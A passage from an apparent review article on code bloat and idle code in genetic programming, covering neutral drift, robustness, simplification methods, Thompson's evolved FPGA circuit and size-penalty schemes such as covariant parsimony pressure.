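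Langdon and Banzhaf found no such balance in the larger populations of their 2019 experiments, which produced the trees with almost 400 million instructions. The task was to fit a polynomial, so fitness could keep improving by tiny amounts, whereas the multiplexer allows only 65 different scores. Each small improvement lets selection act again. With 4,000 trees, some runs made over a thousand improvements, and every generation contained at least two trees less fit than the best. Growth slowed as the trees became more alike in fitness, but it showed no sign of stopping.

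Very few failures are enough to sustain growth. In one run with 500 trees, the last improvement came 2,819 generations before the end. After that, an average of only 0.38 trees per generation were worse than the rest, yet the average tree size still doubled. Populations of 48 trees behaved more like the small multiplexer populations. In ten of eleven runs, trees repeatedly grew past 64 million nodes and then collapsed in size. The other run settled on trees of five nodes, which crossover copied successfully for a million generations.

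### Which theories compete

Price's theorem implies that when operators leave the average program size unchanged, programs grow only if larger ones have more offspring. Protection, removal bias, modification depth and crossover bias each offer a reason why larger programs might have more offspring, and several can operate at once. Langdon and Poli's count explains why the search can nearly always find a longer program that is just as good, and the other theories explain how selection moves the population towards such programs.

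Langdon's multiplexer data help to separate the explanations. In a typical run, 6,695 children scored worse than their two perfect parents. About half were smaller than the parent that supplied their root, 30% were larger, and the rest were the same size. Removal bias predicts this pattern, but the effect was small. Of the parents that supplied the root, 90% were already smaller than the population average, so the failed children were small mainly because their parents were. This suggests that large size itself reduced damage, as both the protection and depth theories predict.

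The simplest form of crossover bias cannot explain this late growth, because those small parents had perfect scores. In the ten long runs with 50 trees, the smallest tree had a median size of 10,513 nodes, far more than a tree needs to do something useful. Crossover bias is a more plausible explanation for growth early in a run, when programs are short and many children are too small for the task.

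The disagreement is over whether idle code causes growth or results from it, and the answer may depend on the form of the program. Luke's marking experiment suggests that trees can grow without protection from inviable code, whereas in Brameier and Banzhaf's results and Stevenson's simulation, idle instructions contribute directly to the growth of linear programs.

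## Neutral code, robustness and the search for better programs

Idle code can spread whether or not it helps evolution find better programs. Some researchers argue that it helps, because evolution can change idle code freely and put it to use later. Others have found that it makes no difference or slows the search.

### How drift can lead to an improvement

A neutral network is a set of programs that have the same fitness and are linked by single changes. *Phenotype Search Trajectory Networks for Linear Genetic Programming* (Hu, Ochoa and Banzhaf, 2022) describes evolution as movement through many such networks. A search that accepts children as fit as their parents can drift across a network until it reaches a portal, a program from which one change leads to a network with better fitness.

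The table below tracks a small Cartesian program for the earlier task of computing 3x. The program has two nodes, A and B, and one number that specifies which node supplies the output.

| Change | Node A | Node B | Output comes from | Result | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | x + x | y − x | A | 2x | 6 |
| B's minus becomes a plus | x + x | y + x | A | 2x | 6 |
| B takes A as an input instead of y | x + x | A + x | A | 2x | 6 |
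| The output moves to B | x + x | A + x | B | 3x | 0 |

The first two changes don't affect the output because nothing uses node B. The third connects it and solves the task. No single change to the starting program gives 3x, so a search that makes one change at a time can follow this route only if it accepts children that are no better than their parents.

In *Cartesian Genetic Programming*, Miller and Thomson (2000) expected unconnected nodes to help in this way. They also warned that adding idle genes isn't enough, because neutral changes help only if they alter what later changes can do.

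### Evidence that neutral changes help

Miller and Thomson tested the idea on the ant-trail problem. Each generation consisted of the best program so far and mutated copies of it. In one version of the search, an equally good copy could replace the best program, and in the other only a better one could. They ran each version 100 times at each of 12 mutation rates. The version that accepted neutral changes succeeded more often at every rate. At its best rate it solved the problem in 93 of 100 runs, compared with 52 for the stricter version at its own best rate.

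Neutral changes can also improve a design in ways that its fitness score doesn't measure. In *Embedding Landscape Neutrality to Build a Bridge* (2000), Vassilev and Miller evolved circuits that multiply two three-bit numbers. All correct circuits had the same fitness, so the search could start from a conventional design and move from one correct circuit to another. *Towards the Automatic Design of More Efficient Digital Circuits* reports that this approach found a multiplier with 23 logic gates, 23.3% fewer than the most efficient conventional design known at the time.

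Accepting equally good children allows two kinds of drift. Explicit drift changes parts that have no connection to the output, such as node B in the example. Implicit drift changes connected parts without affecting fitness. Turner and Miller (2015), in *Neutral genetic drift*, separated the two in Cartesian programs and found that the benefits of explicit drift added to those of implicit drift. Drift helped the search escape local optima, which are programs that no small change can improve.

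*Runtime Analysis of Cartesian Genetic Programming in Evolving Boolean Functions* (Dang, Kalkreuth and Opris, 2026) is the first mathematical analysis of Cartesian genetic programming on logic problems, and it concerns implicit drift. Suppose the target is "a and b and c", and the current program computes "a and b". A neutral change can connect a redundant gate, giving "(a and b) and a". Changing the last input from a to c then completes the program. For this kind of task with n inputs and D available gates, the paper proves that the average number of programs the search must test grows no faster than n × D⁵ if the search accepts only improvements, and no faster than n × D⁴ if it also accepts equally good children. Both results are upper limits, so they don't prove that the stricter search is slower, but it was slower in the paper's experiments.

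### A problem on which idle nodes did harm

Tina Yu and Miller tested neutrality on a harder problem, in which a program must output whether the number of true inputs, out of 12, is even or odd. Programs can only use an operation that checks whether two values are equal. Every program that isn't a solution gets the same score, so fitness can't guide the search. With the best settings, their Cartesian search still succeeded in just over 55% of runs, testing at most 40,000 programs per run, while random sampling of Cartesian programs found no solutions.

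Collins (2006), in *Finding needles in haystacks is harder with neutrality*, compared this result with random sampling that didn't use the Cartesian form:

| Method | Chance of success with 40,000 samples |
|---|---|
| Cartesian search, best reported result | just over 55% |
| Sampling evenly from all formulas of up to 100 operations | 78% |
| A simple random sampler that produces no idle code | 99.97% |

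The Cartesian search did worse because most of its nodes were idle, which left its formulas too short. In a program of 100 nodes, the last node takes its inputs from randomly chosen earlier positions, on average around node 44. That node takes its inputs from around node 16, and the chain continues back in this way, so only about 15 nodes are connected. A solution has to use all 12 inputs, which takes at least 11 operations, and many of the sampled formulas were shorter than that. With 1,000 nodes, the most common number of connected nodes rose from 10 to 48, and the search succeeded more often.

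Even the 78% is low for random sampling. Each input must appear an odd number of times in a solution, so the total number of appearances must be even. A formula with exactly 100 operations has 101 places for inputs, so it can't be a solution, but formulas of this length make up about 92% of those with up to 100 operations. The sampler without idle code did so well because it spread its samples more evenly over the possible lengths.

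Collins's analysis rules out this problem as evidence for neutrality, but it is less informative about tasks where partial solutions score better than useless ones. Collins suggests that on those tasks the bias towards short formulas could help the search find useful fragments early. That might explain some of the successes that others attribute to neutrality, though Collins didn't test it. Dang and colleagues proved that when gates are limited, a Cartesian search needs exponential time to build the same even-or-odd function from exclusive-or gates, even if it can drift by accepting neutral changes.

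Much of the idle code in Cartesian programs may never help the search. Goldman and Punch, in *Analysis of Cartesian Genetic Programming's Evolutionary Mechanisms*, found that on some problems the evolved solution needed less than 1% of the genome. Large parts of the genome had never been used in any ancestor of the solution, so drift there could not have contributed. They got better results on hard problems by shuffling node positions without changing what the program computes. Shuffling is itself a neutral change, but it gives idle nodes new chances to become connected, which fits Miller and Thomson's warning.

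Researchers still disagree about whether neutrality helps evolutionary search. *Neuroevolution in Deep Learning* (2021) attributes the disagreement partly to studies defining neutrality differently, adding it in different ways, and measuring only final performance. *Evolving Graphs with Semantic Neutral Drift* (2018) also calls neutral drift controversial. So far there is better evidence for accepting neutral changes than for carrying large amounts of idle code.

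### Why errors deep in a program disappear

A program is robust if a large share of random changes to it are neutral, meaning that they leave its behaviour the same. Langdon (2022), in *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*, measured a closely related property by injecting errors into evolved trees while they ran. Ten populations of 50,000 trees evolved for 1,000 generations to produce the first 20 Fibonacci numbers. Langdon took one tree from each population and replaced the value at one node at a time with a random number, covering every node and every test case. Of the 9,743,720 errors, 99.7% had no effect on the tree's output.

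The very large trees dominate that average. In the smallest tree, with 771 nodes, errors at 7.5% of the nodes changed at least one output, compared with about 0.1% in the largest, which had 131,159 nodes. The size of the error hardly mattered, since adding 1 to the correct value gave almost the same results as replacing it with a random number.

An error's chance of reaching the root depended on its depth. The share of errors that survived fell exponentially towards the root, with each level stopping between 18% and 28% of those that reached it. At those rates, between 4% and 14% survive ten levels, and fewer than 2% survive twenty. Langdon calls this loss of errors failed disruption propagation.

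Langdon again attributes this to the information that operations lose. For example, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 both give 8, so you can't tell from the 8 which numbers were added. An error disappears when an operation gives the same result for the wrong value as for the right one. Addition of whole numbers can't hide an error in just one of its inputs. If the 3 in 3 + 5 is wrongly changed to 4, for example, the sum changes from 8 to 9. Multiplication by zero can hide such an error, as it did for (y − 7) in the earlier tree.

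Information loss therefore lets errors disappear, but the operations in the program determine how often they do. Langdon looked at cases where adding 1 had no effect and the error stopped at the same node in all 20 tests. In a fifth of them, it stopped at a multiplication by zero. In the rest, it stopped at a function that looks up the program's answer to an earlier test case. If the requested case number is invalid, the function returns a default value, so changing one invalid number to another has no effect.

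This robustness protects offspring from damage, but it also hides changes that might have been the first step towards an improvement. Langdon estimates that the effect of most individual changes more than five to seven levels deep cannot be seen in the output. On this view, large programs might evolve better if they consisted of many shallow parts, each close to a point where its behaviour is tested. The same effect makes ordinary software harder to test, since a bug can corrupt a value deep inside a program without changing the result the tester checks.

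### Robustness without evolution

Programs can be robust without having evolved. In *Deep Genetic Programming Trees are Robust*, Langdon (2022) generated random formulas with 12,500 and 750,000 additions and multiplications. Changes deep inside them seldom affected the result in any of 1,501 test cases. The formulas used 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, in which rounding can hide small differences. For example, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000. Hu and colleagues found that 73.8% of single changes to randomly generated linear programs of six instructions left the programs' behaviour the same.

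Software written by people is robust too, though less so. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues randomly deleted, copied and swapped pieces of code in 22 programs, including 14 production software projects. On average, 36.8% of the changed programs still passed all their tests, and the lowest rate for any program was 21.2%. Robustness was only weakly related to how much of the code the tests covered, so poor tests explained little of it.

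Many of the harmless changes affected code that the programs needed. One example is a sorting program that splits a list in two and sorts each part separately. Swapping the order of the two sorting steps changes how the program runs but not the sorted list it produces.

Schulte and colleagues suggest that software became robust through a kind of selection in which programmers kept and reused code that survived decades of edits and accidents. Langdon's random formulas are robust without any such history, so at least some robustness comes from the way programs compute.

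Schulte and colleagues also inserted bugs into 11 programs and generated 5,000 neutral variants of each, without using the tests that would reveal the bugs. For eight of the programs, at least one variant passed the withheld test. A neutral change can repair a fault that the original tests miss, and presumably it could also introduce one.

### When selection favours robustness

Evolution can also favour robustness directly, even when the more robust type has lower fitness. Suppose that type A makes 10 copies of itself in the time that type B makes 9, but mutation ruins 80% of the A copies it hits and only 30% of the B copies. If 5% of copies mutate, A produces 9.6 intact copies and B about 8.9, so A spreads faster. If half of them mutate, A produces only 6 and B about 7.7. B spreads faster when the mutation rate exceeds about 19%. The calculation is the same as for effective fitness, but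 B's robustness need not come from idle code.

Claus Wilke and colleagues demonstrated this in 2001 with digital organisms, which are programs that copy themselves and compete for computer time. At high mutation rates, organisms that copied themselves slowly but tolerated mutations well displaced faster, more fragile ones. Wilke's team called the effect "survival of the flattest", because the robust type sits on a lower but flatter peak in a plot of fitness.

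Piszcz and Soule (2006), in *Dynamics of Evolutionary Robustness*, looked for the same effect in ordinary genetic programming. They placed two programs that perfectly reproduced the sine function, one with 15 nodes and one with 36, in a starting population of 500. Neither contained idle code, so almost any change would damage it. In many runs, larger programs replaced both, and some of the replacements were less accurate. After 5,000 generations, the best program in each run had an average of 395 nodes and a fitness of 0.86, where higher is better. When the five best programs were copied unchanged into each new generation, the average size was only 70 nodes and the fitness was 0.98. We would expect this difference if selection favors robustness, because a program that is copied unchanged doesn't need to withstand damage.

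Piszcz and Soule inferred robustness from program size instead of measuring it. Their experiment shows that crossover and mutation can eliminate perfect but fragile programs. It is weaker evidence that the larger programs won because they were robust, since programs also grow for other reasons.

### Why long programs often do simple things

Idle code also affects which behaviours evolution finds. The linear programs that Hu and colleagues studied each have six instructions, and each instruction has 200 possible forms. That gives 64 trillion programs, but they can produce only 256 behaviours because they have three true-or-false inputs and one output.

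Some behaviours are far more common than others. If a behaviour needs only two instructions in a six-instruction program, the other four can be idle, and there are up to 200⁴, or 1.6 billion, ways to fill them. A behaviour that needs five instructions leaves only one idle, with at most 200 possibilities. The real numbers are lower, because some instructions would interfere with the working code. In a random sample of a billion programs, almost 109 million always output "false", while only 772 produced the behaviour that Hu and colleagues chose as their hardest target.

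They then ran searches that accepted neutral changes and improvements. On the way to the hardest target, the searches passed mostly through simple, common behaviours. Several behaviours were one wrong answer away from the target, but the searches reached the two simplest of these much more often than the others. Many searches got stuck there and did not find the target within 2,000 steps. The bias towards simplicity helps when a simple behaviour solves the task, but it can hold the search back when the solution is complicated.

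In *How the Combinatorics of Neutral Spaces Leads Genetic Programming to Discover Simple Solutions*, Banzhaf, Hu and Ochoa (2024) reach the same conclusion by counting neutral variants. The number of programs that produce a behaviour falls exponentially as the behaviour becomes more complex. Evolution can therefore find a short working program inside a long one without any reward for brevity. The counting argument is clearest when programs have a maximum length, as in these experiments. Hu and colleagues expect a similar but weaker effect when the limit is looser.

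### The comparison with non-coding DNA

Biologists have a similar dispute about how much non-coding DNA has a function. Michael Lynch argues that a feature can become common without being useful. In small populations, chance can outweigh weak selection, so slightly harmful extra DNA can accumulate. This fits the small amount of non-coding DNA in bacteria, which have enormous populations. Lynch's argument supports the point that surplus material is not evidence of a benefit, but the mechanism differs from the one in Langdon's long runs, where selection drove the growth.

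## Separating working code from idle code

The way to find a program's effective code depends on the program's form. In a linear program, a quick trace through the registers finds most idle instructions. In a tree, researchers usually have to compare what the branches compute, and the result depends on the test data. In a circuit evolved on a real chip, even tracing the wires proved unreliable.

### Tracing a linear program backwards

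The program below reads the inputs x and y and leaves its answer, 3x, in register r0.

```
1   r1 = x + x
2   r2 = x − y
3   r0 = r2 × 7
4   r0 = r1 + x
5   r2 = r0 + y
6   r0 = r0 + 0
```

To find the idle lines, we start at the end of the program with a list of the registers that matter, which at first contains only r0. Then we move up one line at a time. If a line writes to a register on the list, we keep the line, cross that register off, and then add any registers the line reads. A line that writes to any other register is idle.

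| Line | Instruction | Registers that matter after this line | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | r0 = r0 + 0 | r0 | Keep, r0 still matters |
| 5 | r2 = r0 + y | r0 | Idle |
| 4 | r0 = r1 + x | r0 | Keep, r1 now matters instead of r0 |
| 3 | r0 = r2 × 7 | r1 | Idle |
| 2 | r2 = x − y | r1 | Idle |
| 1 | r1 = x + x | r1 | Keep |

Line 3 writes to the output register, but line 4 overwrites the value before anything reads it, so line 3 is idle. Line 2 is also idle because only line 3 uses its result.

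The trace keeps line 6, although adding zero changes nothing, because it tracks only which registers each instruction reads and writes, not the values in them. It therefore finds every structural intron in a program without loops or long jumps, but it misses redundant arithmetic. If a later line multiplied a register by zero, the trace would still keep every instruction that contributed to that register's earlier value. It also cannot replace the two additions in lines 1 and 4 with the single multiplication 3 × x.

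Because the trace ignores values, its result holds for every possible input. It takes about as long as running the program on one test case, so a linear system can strip the idle code from a copy of each program before scoring it. The original stays in the population, where its idle code can keep evolving. If 80% of the instructions are idle, running only the others should be up to five times faster. On a polynomial-fitting task with about that share of idle code, whole runs became 4.5 times faster.

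Finding the redundant arithmetic takes more work. Nordin and Banzhaf disabled one instruction at a time and reran the program, which would remove line 6 here. For a program with 200 instructions and 200 test cases, this method executes up to 8 million instructions, compared with 200 steps for the trace. It also misses pairs of instructions that cancel each other out. Trying every combination of deletions would find those pairs, but a program of only 20 instructions has more than a million combinations. No method can find the shortest equivalent of every program, because no general procedure can decide whether two programs with loops always behave alike.

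### Comparing the branches of a tree

The backward trace can't find idle code in trees of arithmetic, because every node connects to the root. *Simplification of genetic programs* (Javed, Gobet and Lane, 2022) surveys the alternatives. Some systems record which nodes run during testing and delete the rest. Others apply rules of algebra, such as replacing a × 0 with 0, or "if a > 0 then b, otherwise b" with b. A correct rule leaves the program's output unchanged for every input, but experts have to write the rules, and the system can only simplify patterns they thought of.

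Banzhaf and Bakurov avoid rules by comparing outputs. Take the earlier tree for x + (x + x) + 0 × (y − 7), and suppose that the three test cases have x = 1, 2, 3 and y = 4, 1, 6. Scoring the tree already involves calculating the output of every branch, so the algorithm simply records them:

| Branch | Nodes | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| The whole tree | 11 | 3, 6, 9 |
| x + (x + x) | 5 | 3, 6, 9 |
| 0 × (y − 7) | 5 | 0, 0, 0 |
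| x + x | 3 | 2, 4, 6 |
| y − 7 | 3 | −3, −6, −1 |
| 7 | 1 | 7, 7, 7 |
| y | 1 | 4, 1, 6 |
| x | 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

It then looks for branches with matching outputs. It takes the largest branch that has a match, replaces it with the smallest branch that matches it, and repeats this until no matches are left. Here the largest such branch is the whole tree, and its only match is x + (x + x). One replacement therefore removes both the inviable code and the multiplication by zero, without first reducing 0 × (y − 7) to 0.

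The algorithm can also shorten unoptimised code if a shorter version exists elsewhere in the tree. In Banzhaf and Bakurov's example, one branch computes X1 + X1 + X1 and another computes 3 × X1, so the second can replace the first.

Besides this exact simplification, Banzhaf and Bakurov tried an approximate version, which treats two branches as equal if their outputs are close. It measures the distance between every pair of branches in the tree and counts the nearest 2.5%, 5%, 10% or 20% of pairs as close, depending on the setting. This avoids choosing a separate distance threshold for each problem, but some pairs always count as close, however different their outputs are. In our tree, if distance means the average gap between outputs, the 20% setting accepts gaps of up to 2. The whole tree and x + x are 2 apart, so the algorithm would replace a program that correctly computes 3x with one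 that computes 2x.

### How much smaller the trees became

Banzhaf and Bakurov tested both versions on five real datasets, each of which involved predicting a number, such as the strength of concrete or how much of a drug reaches the bloodstream. Each of the 30 runs bred 100 trees for 100 generations without a limit on depth. They scored the programs on 70% of the data and tested them on the rest. The algorithm simplified copies of the trees, so it did not affect how the originals evolved.

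Exact simplification made the trees two to three times smaller on average. The simplified trees still grew over the generations, though much more slowly than the originals, so either some of the growth was in working code or the algorithm missed some of the idle code. The algorithm would miss, for example, any needlessly long calculation that had no shorter equivalent in the same tree. Simplified and original trees should give identical predictions, but in about 1% of cases rounding errors in large trees made them differ slightly.

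Approximate simplification made the trees 10 to 20 times smaller and reduced the population's average error on both the training and test data. But the best programs got worse, and with the coarser settings, the best simplified program barely improved during the run. The average error probably fell because many trees in a population are poor, and greatly simplifying a poor tree can make its predictions less extreme.

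In one of the best programs from the concrete slump dataset, exact simplification removed a branch that was multiplied by zero, and the 2.5% setting removed nothing more. The coarser settings reduced the program to a single node, which Banzhaf and Bakurov describe as of little use. The twofold to threefold reduction is the better estimate of how much idle code the trees contained, because the larger figure includes code that the best programs needed.

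Other approximate methods limit the damage by checking the program's error. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) describes one by La Cava and colleagues that repeatedly deletes pieces and keeps a deletion only if the error stays within a set tolerance. The amount of computation is a separate problem, since comparing every pair of branches in a tree of 1,000 nodes takes almost 500,000 comparisons. *Inexact Simplification of Symbolic Regression Expressions with Locality-sensitive Hashing* (2024) also replaces branches according to their outputs, but uses hashing, which can group similar items without comparing every pair.

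### Code that is idle only on the test cases

Even exact simplification is exact only for the data used. Consider this program, tested on x = 1, 2 and 3:

```
if x > 10 then 30 else x + (x + x)
```

The outputs are 3, 6 and 9, the same as for x + (x + x) alone. Output matching would therefore delete the condition and the 30, as would a method that removes nodes that never run. But at x = 20, the original program gives 30 and the simplified one gives 60.

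Whether the deletion is a mistake depends on the task. If the program is supposed to compute 3x, the deleted branch was a hidden error and the simplified program is better. If it is supposed to charge 3 per item up to a maximum of 30, the simplified program is broken. The three test cases fit both tasks, so we can't use them to determine which one was intended.

Helmuth, McPhee and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Generalization of Evolved Programs through Automatic Simplification*, measured how often each of these happens. They took about 900 evolved programs for 24 problems, most of them from introductory programming courses. All the programs passed every training case, but only some also passed unseen tests. To simplify a program, they removed random pieces, one or a few at a time, and undid any change that altered the error on any training case. They ran five variants of this procedure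 100 times each on every program, with 10,000 attempted changes per run. On most problems the programs shrank to half their size or less.

| Before simplification | Simplified versions | Passed the unseen tests | Failed the unseen tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program failed the unseen tests | 156,404 | 53,787 (34%) | 102,617 (66%) |
| Program passed the unseen tests | 293,000 | 289,265 (98.7%) | 3,735 (1.3%) |

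About 13% of the time, removing code that had no effect on the training cases changed whether the program passed the unseen tests. Behaviour must have changed at least that often, since a program that still fails may fail in a different way.

Most of the changes were improvements, and the overall pass rate rose from 65% to 76%. Helmuth and colleagues suggest that large programs contain makeshift parts fitted to individual training cases. Another, simpler reason to expect improvement is that selection had not tested what the removed code would do on other inputs, so when that code did affect a new answer, it was more likely to spoil it than to correct it.

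Whether a particular program still works on unseen cases after simplification can depend on chance. One of the six programs for the Double Letters problem passed the unseen tests before simplification, but only 37 of the 100 simplified versions produced by one variant of the procedure passed them. All 100 gave the same results on the training cases, and they differed only in which pieces the procedure happened to remove.

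### The circuit that told two tones apart

The backward trace doesn't depend on test data, but it assumes that instructions can influence each other only through registers. This is true by definition in a programming language, but an experiment at the University of Sussex showed that it isn't true of physical hardware. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996) describes how Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit directly on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose cells can be rewired by changing the contents of its memory.

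The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson provided no components outside the chip and no clock to time the signal, which would have made the task easy. Each cell reacts within about 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

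Evolution could use a 10 by 10 corner of the chip's cells. A string of 1,800 bits specified what each cell computed and how it connected to its four neighbours. The string had a fixed length, as in a Cartesian program. Thompson bred 50 strings at a time for 5,000 generations. To score a string, the computer loaded it onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured how much the average output voltage differed between the tones. The whole experiment took two to three weeks.

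The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts. By generation 220, the best one roughly copied its input. Over the next few thousand generations, the outputs for the two tones gradually became distinct, often through voltage patterns that Thompson says would look absurd to a digital designer. The last visible faults were gone by about generation 4,100.

#### Finding the cells that mattered

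Thompson first traced every path that led to the output, much like the backward pass through a linear program. Only about half of the cells and wires were on such a path.

The second step was to clamp cells, fixing their outputs at a constant 0 or 1. A program picked a cell at random, clamped it, and tested the circuit again. If performance dropped, the program released the cell. Otherwise, it left the cell clamped and tried another. This gradually built up the largest set of cells that could be clamped together without affecting the circuit's behaviour.

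The automatic search wrongly left some cells clamped in one corner of the array. Clamping any one of them reduced performance too little to measure, but clamping them together reduced it noticeably. Thompson had to settle those cases by watching an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time. Testing parts one by one can miss small effects that add up, just as it can miss backup parts in a neural network.

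The final circuit had 32 working cells. Thompson suggests that the number may be small because this kind of evolution tends to favour circuits that mutations seldom damage. Each child had 2.7 mutated bits on average. If every bit in a working cell mattered and no other bit did, a circuit with 32 working cells would escape damage about 42% of the time, and one with 50 about 26%. Nordin and Banzhaf described the same pressure towards short working code in linear programs.

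Some of the 32 cells had no path to the output, so the trace had ruled them out, but clamping them made the circuit worse. For most, the effect was small, such as stray pulses or a short delay when the tone changed. Clamping one cell had a severe effect, even though no neighbouring cell used the value it computed. Thompson concluded that these cells must affect the others by some route other than the normal wiring, perhaps through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

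#### Dependence on the chip and its temperature

A circuit that relies on the physical properties of its components should be sensitive to changes in them, and this circuit was sensitive to temperature. During evolution, the chip's temperature stayed within about 5 degrees of 31.2°C, and the circuit worked perfectly across that range. Thompson then heated the chip to 43.0°C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. At both temperatures the circuit still largely distinguished the tones, but its output for one of them was no longer steady. Heating and cooling had shifted the range of frequencies at which the output switched.

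Thompson also loaded the final population onto a different region of the same chip. The best circuit lost about 7% of its fitness, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect. After 100 more generations in the new region, evolution had restored perfect performance. Performance was also worse in later tests on another chip of the same model. The circuit's performance thus depended partly on the particular piece of silicon on which it evolved.

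#### What later analysis explained

Researchers later studied the circuit by measuring its power use, routing internal signals to the outside, simulating it, and rebuilding it from separate chips. They found that it responds to the length of each high pulse in the input, which is 500 microseconds for the slower tone and 50 for the faster one. Most of the circuit settles into a fixed state within 20 nanoseconds of the start of a pulse. The output changes only after the pulse ends, within 200 nanoseconds. Some trace of the pulse's length must therefore persist in the chip, although the measurements detected no activity during the pulse.

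The researchers could explain what the circuit does after the pulse ends. One part starts to oscillate in a way that depends on how long the pulse lasted, and two other parts turn the first moments of that oscillation into a steady output. This depends on precise signal delays between the parts, and the unconnected cells all lie on or right next to the paths of those signals. In simulation, changing the delays had much the same effect as interfering with the cells. The unconnected cells therefore seem to matter because they fine-tune the timing.

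The researchers couldn't explain how the chip retains the length of the pulse. Neither the simulation nor the rebuilt circuit could tell the tones apart. The researchers ruled out several explanations, including heat from the circuit itself and very short pulses circulating unseen. Their best guess was that an unidentified part of the chip slowly gains or loses electric charge during the pulse.

They also examined the first circuit in the evolutionary run that responded to frequency at all. Its immediate predecessor didn't, yet the two circuits had identical logic diagrams and differed only in details such as where a cell took an input that its function ignored. Under the backward trace, those differences would count as changes to idle structure.

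## Penalties on program size and their side effects

Simplifying a program after a run makes it easier to understand, but by then the computer has spent time copying and running the idle code. Most users therefore restrict size during the run as well. Restrictions save computing time, but they can block useful changes, and some make programs grow faster at first.

### Ways to restrict size

| Method | What the computer does |
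|---|---|
| Fixed limit | Rejects any child above a set size or depth, and usually copies a parent instead |
| Dynamic limit | Does the same, but raises the limit if the oversized child is the best program so far |
| Length penalty | Subtracts an amount proportional to length from each program's fitness |
| Tie-breaking | Prefers the shorter of two programs with equal fitness |
| Random discarding | Gives some of the longer-than-average programs a score so bad that they can't become parents |
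| Length quotas | Sets how many programs of each length the next generation can contain |
| Simplification | Replaces programs in the population with shorter equivalents |

Koza's traditional limit is 17 levels. If every operation takes two arguments, a tree with 17 levels can have 131,071 nodes, so a lot of idle code can build up before the limit applies. Tie-breaking works from the start, but only between programs with exactly equal scores. A formula whose error is a millionth lower than another's wins even if it is a hundred times longer.

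A length penalty can outweigh such tiny improvements, but it penalizes working instructions as much as idle ones. Its strength is also hard to choose, because a weak penalty lets programs keep growing and a strong one can make a tiny, useless program score better than a long one that works.

### The penalty that keeps average length steady

*Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming* (Poli and McPhee, 2008) used Price's theorem to calculate the right strength for the size penalty during the run. The derivation below assumes that higher fitness is better, that a program's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its fitness, and that crossover doesn't change the average length.

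Let L be the population's mean length and F its mean fitness. A program with twice the fitness of another has twice the expected offspring, so the expected mean length of the next generation is the mean of (length × fitness) divided by F. Subtracting L gives the expected change:

```
expected change = (mean of (length × fitness) − L × F) / F
                = covariance(length, fitness) / F
```

Now replace fitness with fitness − c × length, where c is the strength of the penalty. The covariance becomes:

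```
covariance(length, fitness) − c × variance(length)
```

The expected change is zero when this expression is zero, so the right penalty is:

```
c = covariance(length, fitness) / variance(length)
```

The penalty for each instruction is the slope of the best-fitting straight line on a plot of fitness against program length, so it equals the average gain in fitness that comes with one more instruction.

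Take five programs with a mean length of 30 and a mean fitness of 8:

| Length | Fitness | Chance of selection | Fitness after penalty | Chance of selection after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 10.0% | 2.2 | 16.9% |
| 20 | 6 | 15.0% | 2.4 | 18.5% |
| 30 | 9 | 22.5% | 3.6 | 27.7% |
| 40 | 10 | 25.0% | 2.8 | 21.5% |
| 50 | 11 | 27.5% | 2.0 | 15.4% |

We get the covariance by multiplying each program's distance from the mean length by its distance from the mean fitness, then averaging the products. The products are 80, 20, 0, 20 and 60, so the covariance is 36. The variance of the lengths is 200. Without a penalty, the mean length should rise by 36 / 8 = 4.5, to 34.5. With c = 36 / 200 = 0.18, it should stay at 30.

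The penalty has a cost, however. The program with the highest fitness is now the least likely to become a parent.

The same algebra can also make the mean length change by a chosen amount, d, in each generation:

```
c = (covariance − d × F) / (variance − d × L)
```

To shrink the five programs by an average of 2 instructions, c must be (36 + 16) / (200 + 60) = 0.20. Raising the penalty slightly, from 0.18 to 0.20, is thus enough to make the steady average size fall. In experiments, Poli and McPhee controlled the average size tightly, even when they let it grow in some phases of a run and forced it to shrink in others.

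A fixed penalty has no such control. If all five programs later reached a fitness of 11 but kept their lengths, length and fitness would be unrelated, and no penalty would be needed to hold the mean length steady. Keeping c at 0.18 would then cut the mean length by about 6.4 instructions in one generation. The penalty could even make the population collapse to tiny programs. At c = 0.18, a one-instruction program with a fitness of 4 scores 3.82, while the 50-instruction program with a fitness of 11 scores 2.

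The formula controls only total length, so idle code can still take up a growing share of each program. It also needs changes for tournaments, where a program's number of offspring depends on its rank and not on how far ahead it is.

The penalty can also reduce overfitting, in which programs fit the training data better but do worse on new data. The system in *Overfitting detection and adaptive covariant parsimony pressure for symbolic regression* (2011) detects overfitting from the correlation between scores on training and validation data. It shortens programs when it detects overfitting and otherwise lets them grow. This reduced overfitting on two real datasets.

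### Comparing the methods

Silva developed a dynamic limit on tree depth that doesn't require choosing a penalty strength. The limit starts at 6 levels, the maximum depth of the initial random trees, and rises only when a deeper tree is the best so far. In early tests on two problems, it did better than tie-breaking, and the two methods together did best.

A larger comparison covered four standard problems: fitting a polynomial, the ant trail, a five-input parity function, and an 11-input multiplexer. Each method had 30 runs of 50 generations with 1,000 trees. The basic dynamic depth limit matched the fitness of Koza's fixed limit on all four problems and produced significantly smaller trees. Stricter versions, which also lowered the limit when a shallower tree became the best, did worse than the fixed limit on the polynomial.

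Dynamic limits on the number of nodes were less successful, and most versions had significantly worse fitness on most of the problems. Neither the amount of inviable code, population diversity nor tree shape consistently separated the successful methods from the others, so the measurements didn't explain the difference.

On the polynomial and the ant trail, the methods that succeeded most often also had the most inviable code. This is weak evidence that inviable code helps, because there was hardly any inviable code on the polynomial, and on the multiplexer the method with the most was not among the most successful.

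Silva also tried limiting the total size of the population instead of the size of each program. Both approaches controlled bloat, but limiting each program was more efficient.

Another method changes how child programs are created. The prune and plant operator cuts a branch from a tree and adds the branch to the population as a separate program. In *Bloat Control Operators and Diversity in Genetic Programming*, this substantially reduced average tree size on all four test problems without making the final solutions worse.

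### What researchers have proved

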